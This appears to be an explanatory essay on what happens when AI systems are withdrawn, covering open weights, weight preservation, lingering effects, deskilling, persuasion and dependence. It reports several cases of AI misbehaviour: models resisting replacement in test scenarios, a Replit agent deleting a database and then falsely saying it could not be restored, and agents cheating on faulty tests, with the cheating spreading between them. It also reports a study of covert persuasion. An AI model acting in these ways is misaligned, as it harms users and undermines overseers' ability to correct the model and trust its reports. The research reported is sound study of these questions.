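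Both sides of this argument have money at stake, since many of the signatories sell chips, computing or products that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Some independent evidence supports each position. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with allowing outside researchers to do safety research on a model near the frontier. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a harm that no developer can now end by withdrawing a model.

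Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, leave loss of control, a commonly feared danger, off their list. They found no substantial evidence that people are more likely to lose control of AI systems when the weights are published than when they are kept closed. For deliberate misuse, they want developers to set stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because developers can't add most protections once the weights are public.

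There are positions in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. By this standard, publishing a model that resembles ten others adds little risk. But the report also warns that small additions can accumulate, so a series of releases could each pass the test and together greatly increase the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on how safe the developer has shown the model to be.

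Both sides accept that releasing a model's weights is permanent, but they disagree about how dangerous the models are and who would gain most from them. The degree of danger matters because, as in the two-period example, a larger possible loss makes the removable version the better choice at a lower probability of harm. A slightly unreliable translation model could reasonably be released with open weights. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, even a small probability of harm would justify keeping it closed, unless equally capable models were already public.

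### Published weights compared with particles in the air

Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model after its release, just as nobody can collect particles injected into the stratosphere. But the particles fall out on their own within a few years, whereas model files don't decay.

The number of people who use a published model may fall over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a published model soon has better rivals, and most users have little reason to stay with it. Suppose that monthly downloads start at 3 million and halve every six months. After three years they will have fallen to about 47,000, but people will have downloaded the model about 26 million times in total. Even though many of those downloads will be repeats, the number of copies in existence could still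 be far larger than at the start.

These numbers are only illustrative, because it is hard to find out how many people are running an open-weight model. Download counts don't show which copies are still in use.

Falling use also reduces some harms much more than others. An old model becomes less useful for breaking into computers as engineers repair the flaws it can find, but its ability to explain how to make a pathogen doesn't lose value in this way, because the biology stays the same. Someone who wants a model without safeguards also has a reason to keep an old one that works after everybody else has moved on. The largest models need expensive computers, which limits how many people can run them, but storing the file until computing gets cheaper costs very little.

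A small test release of particles clears by itself. A developer can't test open weights in the same way, because anyone who receives a copy can make more, so a small release could become a very large one.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A withdrawal can be a mistake, so it helps if someone can undo it. A provider that stores a model's weights can put the model back into service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the provider deletes the weights, retraining on the same data would probably not reproduce the model exactly.

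This makes it less costly to act on weak evidence. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of removing a harmful technology and a 30% chance of withdrawing a benign one by mistake, the removable version was worth 3.7, less than the 4 of the permanent version. That assumed that a mistaken withdrawal lasted for the whole second period. If the operator discovers the mistake and restores the technology halfway through, the loss from false alarms is halved:

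0.8 + 6 × 0.8 − 3.2 × 0.3 ≈ 4.6

The removable version is then the better choice.

*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The company gave several reasons. Some customers value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. More speculatively, the company thought retirement might matter morally to the models themselves.

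In late 2026, Anthropic still repeated the commitment in its list of retired models, and added that it hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point". For now, few preserved models are available to the public. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying Claude.ai users can still use the model and developers can apply for access, but the company hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

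Some critics think storing a retired model doesn't address the main objection to retiring it. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired and that overriding it could damage the behaviour of later models. Customers face more practical limits, because a promise to store a model for the lifetime of a company ends if the company fails, and a business whose product depends on a stored model can't use it until the provider decides to run it again.

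Stored weights can also be stolen. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the model as one form of shutdown, and that would be safer for a very dangerous model. Anthropic's commitment covers all its publicly released models, with no stated exception for dangerous ones. Keeping the weights lets a provider restore a model it withdrew by mistake, but the provider then can't be sure that a model it was right to withdraw will stay out of use.

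## What remains after an AI system is removed

If a provider withdraws a model and no copy survives elsewhere, the model can't do anything new. But the effects of its earlier work remain, some for only weeks and some permanently. Programmers still have the code it wrote, customers have already read its emails, and people who talked to it may have changed their minds.

### Discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Deleting the models would not fix them or erase the researchers' knowledge of them.

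The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. That may keep the details within a small group for a while, but other laboratories now know from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, destroying their own models and notes would only delay the problem.

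Ending the harm requires replacing the cryptography, because knowing how to break the old methods does little damage once nobody uses them. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both companies have moved up the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Old data is an exception if the weaknesses affect encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Data is at risk if

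x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years until its owner replaces the encryption, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break it. Suppose an attack is ten years away. An owner who takes four years to switch puts at risk any data that must stay secret for more than six years. Switching in one year raises that limit to nine. Medical records that must stay private for 30 years are at risk either way.

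Anthropic had earlier published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and check that it recovers keys. The attack would still work if Anthropic deleted Claude.

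A mathematical proof found by AI also doesn't depend on the model that found it. If the proof is in a form that a program such as Lean can check, mathematicians can confirm it and build on it after the model is removed, though experts still have to make sure that the theorem states what they meant. Like a repaired security flaw, a correct proof is a lasting change that nobody would want to undo. But if a provider withdraws a model because it makes subtle mistakes, everyone who relied on its unchecked answers has to review them.

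### Actions, and tools that undo them

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by sending emails, making payments or editing files. Switching the agent off does not undo these actions. Someone can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, and a bank may be able to recover a payment if it learns of the mistake in time. But a customer who has read an email will still know what it said. The "undo send" button in an email program works only because the program holds each message back for a few seconds.

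Researchers once hoped to make agents avoid irreversible acts by changing what the agents aim for. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a penalty that grows when an agent makes other states of the world harder to reach. It uses a measure of how easily the agent could get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action can achieve

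Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is slightly below 1. R equals 1 if the agent is already in y, a little less if y is a few steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum covers every state s in S, the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in S. The agent tries to maximise its reward minus a multiple of the penalty.

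Suppose a world has only two states, γ is 0.99, and the baseline is the starting state. The penalty is 0.005 if the agent moves a chair that it could move back in one step, and 0.5, a hundred times as large, if it breaks a vase that nobody can mend.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. An agent that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to prevent other people's irreversible acts as well as its own. In one simulated test, such an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person can't eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would have been without the agent, a different fault appears. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

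These tests took place in small grid worlds. Nobody can list every possible state of a company's computers, let alone of the customers and banks they communicate with, so the formula can't be applied directly to a modern agent. The formula also gives equal weight to keeping every state reachable, including bad ones.

Current tools for undoing an AI agent's actions are part of the software around the agent. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued in *GoEX* (2024) that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than before. They proposed letting people undo an agent's actions and limiting the possible damage from actions that can't be undone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a checkpoint before it edits files, so a user can return to the earlier version. The checkpoints don't cover files that the agent changes by running other commands, and they can't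 retrieve anything it has sent to another company's computers.

Outside the operator's own systems, software can sometimes take a compensating action. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and emailed the itinerary to a client, the software can cancel both bookings, perhaps for a fee, but can only send the client a correction. To deal with this, an operator can let the agent edit files freely but require a person's approval before it sends or pays anything. The Royal Society's idea of an encapsulated method applies here, because actions are easiest to undo while their effects stay inside a system that someone controls.

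People also have to know that an undo tool works, and they can't rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database and then told him that he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked.

### Code and text

Later AI systems may not clean up the code that a withdrawn model leaves behind. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted a cheat in a software project, made it look as though someone had approved it, and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the cheat. This is one engineer's test of one agent, so it shows only that a fault can remain after many runs of a capable tool.

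Programmers eventually replace old code. In *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (2016), the engineer Erik Bernhardsson traced how long individual lines lasted in a number of open-source projects, and estimated that half of them disappeared in a little over three years. At that rate, about an eighth would remain after ten years. People wrote most of the code in these projects, and AI-written code may last for a longer or shorter time. Some risky code also lasts longer than average, since programmers are least likely to replace code that appears to work.

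If an agent's contributions are labeled in a project's history, engineers can find and review them all. Model-written text on the internet rarely has such a label. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that suddenly became more common after chatbots appeared, such as "delves". They estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The method estimates the total but doesn't identify individual abstracts, so a publisher couldn't use it to find the ones to remove or recheck. Other websites also copy model-written text, and developers train new models on it.

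### Skills

People who rely on an AI system may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

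Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the clinics introduced the software with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

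The result may reflect more than lost skill, because the clinics changed in other ways between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thought the heavier workload might explain the fall. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

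The detection rate with AI in the second period supports this caution. It was 25.3%, still below the earlier rate without AI. If the software normally helps, as most trials have found, something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without it. But Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences and still found a decline. They also note that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths may have been mainly less dangerous ones.

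The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study can't show what happens after a clinic removes it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested removal directly. Thirteen doctors in three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as judged by eye, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

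| Study | Doctors | When the later examinations took place | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | While the clinics still used AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After removal | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After removal | 31.9% | 36.3% |

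Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that interval. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear after the AI is removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

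The Norwegian trial can't settle the question either. Its experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited, but they were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. The trial also compares whole phases, so it could easily miss a few weeks of worse performance just after the software was switched off, when a hospital that had suddenly lost its AI would most need its doctors' skill.

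A third group, led by Okumura, followed doctors in Japan for three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), the group found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI across more than 4,700 matched cases, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single centre, and some of its researchers had developed the software. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the AI is running and should stop when the clinic removes it, although a patient whose cancer was missed would still have the cancer.

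Evidence from other work is thinner. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and gave up more often. Random assignment makes it much clearer than in the Polish study that the AI caused the decline, but the trials don't establish how long it lasts. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly found that the evidence doesn't show how large or lasting the harm to doctors' diagnostic skill is.

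All these studies concern people who had a skill before they began using AI. Someone who has only ever read scans with AI help may have no earlier skill to recover. In that case the loss would grow as experienced staff retired, and a hospital could reverse it only by training people to read scans without AI.

### Opinions

Conversations with AI can change people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI systems reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They traced the advantage to the systems' ability to quickly supply large amounts of information.

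A chatbot has fewer chances to persuade people in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they built. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics, basic income never came up for 40% of the people given the quietly persuasive version.

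Both figures come from the end of the experiment, so they don't show how long the change lasted. Velez and colleagues did measure persistence in a side test, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. One group's version took a favourable view of social media and the other's was balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect decayed exponentially, its e-folding time was

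3 weeks ÷ ln(0.168 ÷ 0.101) ≈ 6 weeks

This estimate is rough. The margins of error are wide enough that the effect may not have faded at all, and two measurements are too few to distinguish a steady decline from a quick drop to a lasting level.

Other follow-ups have found different rates of fading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the contest with debaters, found that between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month, which implies an e-folding time of about a month. But in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the study found no fading of this effect over two months. A convincing fact about a subject someone cares about may change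 their view for longer than an argument about a policy they rarely think about.

A brief change of mind can also have lasting results. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donor who loses interest a month later has still given the money, and a voter who returns to an old opinion after an election can't change their vote. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence yet of AI persuading people on a large scale outside studies. If that is right, these lasting results are small for now.

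### Communities

On 15 October 2026, the website decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its users were hobbyists who rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. AI can now do much of this work, and the site said AI had broken the community side of it, according to a 404 Media report that month.

If every AI model disappeared tomorrow, the rebuilt code would survive and the volunteers would still know much of how to do the work. But they would have to find one another again, agree on how to share tasks, and attract newcomers who might have taken up something else. A single closure doesn't measure how long that would take. People may also simply prefer the faster method.

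The evidence that AI can shrink a community is stronger than the evidence that the community recovers once the AI is removed. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Nobody has been able to measure a recovery, because ChatGPT has remained available. Even if it were removed, the public answers that programmers didn't write during those months would still be missing unless someone wrote them later.

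### Habits that spread between AI agents

AI agents often work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's bad habit can outlast that agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that rejected correct programs. An agent could pass the test only by writing code to trick it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the fault.

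With one model that Vaid tested, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Removing the agent that cheated first would not have helped, because its work would still have been in the record.

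The habit of cheating could also carry over to a new task. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, 39% cheated. The models' parameters never changed during the experiments, so the habit existed only in the text that an agent could still read.

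This makes the habit much easier to remove than most human ones. An operator can start new agents and clear the shared record, though this also deletes any useful work the record held. Adding a correction is less reliable. Even with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

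The habit doesn't always spread or last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may also explain why none of Mawer's 200 runs copied the planted cheat, although Mawer attributes that to the rules for accepting work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

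The problem would be worse if developers trained new models on records like these. Vaid cites earlier research in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks during training went on to cheat on others. A habit in a model's parameters would survive a fresh start, so the developer would have to retrain the model or withdraw it too.

### Which residue fades by itself

The table sorts the residue of AI systems by whether it fades without anyone's help, as stratospheric particles do.

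| Residue | Does it fade if nobody acts? | How fast | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published discoveries | No | – | Replace whatever the discovery makes unsafe |
| Sent messages and completed payments | No | – | Correct, refund or compensate |
| Code | No, but routine rewriting removes some | Half in about three years, in older projects | Review and replace it |
| Text on the internet | Probably not | Unknown | Little, unless it has a label |
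| Loss of skill | Perhaps, if the person had the skill before | Unknown | Practise without AI |
| Changed opinions | Often, but not always | About one to two months in some studies | Offer better information |
| Damaged communities | Unknown | Unknown | Rebuild them |
| Agents' habits | Not while the shared record remains | At once, mostly, with a fresh start | Clear the record |

The difference matters most when a problem goes unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a system adds residue at a steady rate a for a time T before someone withdraws it. If the residue fades with an e-folding time τ, the amount left at the moment of withdrawal is

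a × τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

If it never fades, the amount is simply a × T.

If a chatbot adds one unit of changed opinion each week, and these changes fade with an e-folding time of six weeks, about 6 units will have built up after a year. The total will still be about 6 after ten years, because old effects fade as fast as new ones arrive. A stratospheric aerosol layer levels off in the same way. A system that adds one unit of permanent residue each week leaves 52 units after a year and 520 after ten. Withdrawing that system after one year instead of ten would prevent 90% of the residue. Withdrawing the chatbot nine years sooner would spare people nine years of its influence, but the same amount would be left to fade afterwards.

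Permanent effects can still become harmless. For example, once engineers replace broken cryptography everywhere, the discovery that broke it threatens only the data that attackers have already copied. But withdrawing the model isn't enough to achieve this. It takes separate, deliberate work, often by people who had nothing to do with the model.

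## What breaks when an AI system is taken away

Withdrawing a system can leave things to clean up, and the withdrawal itself can also do harm, which is called Rebound. Researchers can only simulate Rebound for planetary cooling. But governments and companies have already taken AI systems away from large numbers of people, usually with little warning, and technical failures have cut other people off for a few hours at a time.

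### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, four months after its release, and OpenAI blocked users in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing the concerns. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept ChatGPT throughout, so economists could compare them with Italian programmers using public activity records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

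Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after it. They found no significant change in Italian programmers' overall output, but the chance that a user completed one routine task, resolving a bug report or request, on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down, though they can't rule out that it had been a distraction.

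In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. They compared Italy with France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

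The longer period explains only part of this disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues also found a fall of 7.9% in the first week alone, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted about half of all users as less experienced, and recorded whether each user produced anything on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user produced in a week. A novice who worked on more days but made fewer changes would score higher on the daily measure and lower on the weekly one.

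It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Bonabi and colleagues write that novices did not fully recover in the four weeks after access returned, but also report that no group's output in those weeks differed significantly from its level before the ban. Output for programmers as a whole was back to normal within the month.

Some Italians got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier analysis of about 8,000 users, reported that software releases fell by about 50% for two working days while people found workarounds. The two economists have since replaced it with the larger analysis, which doesn't repeat the figure.

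The teams disagree about whether Italians could have switched to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, stayed available. To test whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They treat these figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. But switching would make output fall less in the supported languages, as it did, and the margins of error are too wide to rule switching out.

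Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Investors didn't know the ban would last only four weeks, so the gap may reflect fear of a long ban more than damage already done.

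### Outages

Outages make cleaner experiments than bans because they don't arise from a political dispute and nobody can prepare for them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours between February and August 2023. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) reports that these lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news.

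Other outage studies found similar effects. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that share prices absorbed information more slowly. These effects are not serious harms, since an investor who waits two hours to trade may lose nothing. But the studies show that people quickly felt the loss of a tool that was then less than a year old.

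### How much programming now depends on AI

The Italian figures are also a poor guide to what a ban would do today, because programmers use AI far more than they did in 2023. By late 2024, AI was writing roughly 30% of US contributors' new Python functions on GitHub, according to a study in *Science* cited by Dubach. Dubach also reports that the company DX, in a measurement covering 4.2 million developers, put AI's share of code in live products at 26.9%.

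The increase in programmers' output with AI tools is a better guide to what would be lost without them than the share of code AI writes, because programmers could write some of that code themselves. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. If losing the tools exactly undid these gains, code changes would fall by 64% and projects by 33%. Even the smaller fall is about five times the one Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy.

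Many programmers are now reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming by paying 57 experienced developers $50 an hour and randomly forbidding AI on some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others refused to join the study, though this may partly be because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour.

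Developers who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to. In METR's previous experiment, in early 2025, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. METR thinks newer tools do speed them up, but the size of the gain is hard to estimate because some people and tasks are missing from its later study. When Claude failed on 24 February 2026, one startup founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, and said he hadn't written a line of code himself for two months, according to NDTV.

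### The recall of Fable 5

The US order of 12 June 2026 removed a far more capable system than the one Italy had banned. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was a letter, signed by the Commerce Secretary, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Fable and Mythos models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department approved access for some trusted partners before the 19-day shutdown ended.

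Anthropic said the government had shown it only a narrow way around the safeguards, and objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A senior official blamed the company, saying its response to the government's concerns had led to the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

However, Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier, so customers had had little time to become dependent on them. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, and most customers could go back to whatever they had been using the week before. The recall inconvenienced many people, but it can't show what would happen if a government withdrew a model that businesses had relied on for a year.

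### Lost companions

Removing an AI system does a different kind of damage to people who depend on it for company. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, removed erotic roleplay because of concerns about children's exposure to it, and gave users no notice. Roughly half of users had designated their companion as a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), and after the change many said that it had been "lobotomized".

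*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the change as a natural experiment. On a Replika forum with 60,000 members, the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Some users reported suicidal thoughts. The data cover posts, not individual users, so they don't measure how many users became ill or how long their distress lasted. *AI Gossip* (2025) notes that the company later restored some of the erotic features for paying users.

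Replika's companions kept their names and most of their abilities after the app update. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* argues that users mourned because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. If that is right, a provider can cause grief just by repairing a fault, without withdrawing anything.

OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and about 13% practical dependence on it, with 6% expressing both. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

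Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the newer models were worse. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* gives more weight to users who had spent months adapting their work to GPT-4o and to paying customers who objected to losing the choice. Both reactions appear in the posts. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general.

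How OpenAI handled the change seems to have mattered about as much as the loss itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. Of these, 14.9% described experiences with GPT-4o, and 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

### Comparison with termination shock

Parker and Irvine's conditions for a termination shock, adapted to AI, are that people rely heavily on the system, it stops suddenly, and it stays off for a long time. All of these withdrawals were sudden, at least at first.

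| Withdrawal | Heavy reliance? | Long absence? | Main effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Not yet | Four weeks | Programmers' output unchanged, or down 6.4% |
| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Among some investors | Up to four hours | Trading volume down roughly 10% |
| Replika's roleplay, 2023 | Yes, emotionally | Lasting for some users | Mental-health posts up fivefold |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Yes, for some users | Soon restored to paying users | Protests |
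| Fable 5, 2026 | Little, after three days | 19 days | No figure for customers' work |

Only the Replika change came close to meeting all three conditions, and it affected one feature of one app. So the mild results elsewhere are weak evidence that a large withdrawal would be mild.

The timing of the harm also differs. After a halt in planetary cooling, operators have months to restart before temperatures rise much, because the oceans warm slowly. AI systems have no such buffer, and investors in Cheng and colleagues' study felt the loss of AI within half an hour. But if an AI system is withdrawn for a long time, the daily damage should shrink as people find workarounds, while the damage from a cooling halt grows for years.

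Restoring an AI system doesn't undo everything at once, because some work will have piled up. If a firm loses a share s of its capacity for d days, and afterwards has a share h to spare, then

days needed to clear the backlog = d × s ÷ h

Suppose a firm lost a third of its capacity for the 12 working days that Fable 5 was unavailable. With 5% spare capacity it would need 80 working days to catch up, and with 20% it would need 20. This assumes that all the work can wait, which is true of most software work but not of work in an emergency ward.

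The main difference is that stopping planetary cooling releases warming that has kept building up, whereas withdrawing AI mostly takes away capacity that people had gained. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. When the ChatGPT group lost access, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained unusually similar.

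Whether losing an AI system leaves a firm worse off than before it adopted AI depends on how the firm used the productivity gain. Suppose AI lets each employee do 50% more. A firm that keeps all its staff raises its output from 100 to 150, and falls back to 100 if the AI disappears. A firm that keeps its output at 100 and cuts a third of its staff falls to 67. Both lose a third of their current output, but only the firm that cut staff ends up producing less than it did before AI. Lost skills would reduce its output further. Managers know how many staff they have cut, but they may not notice lost skills while the AI is working.
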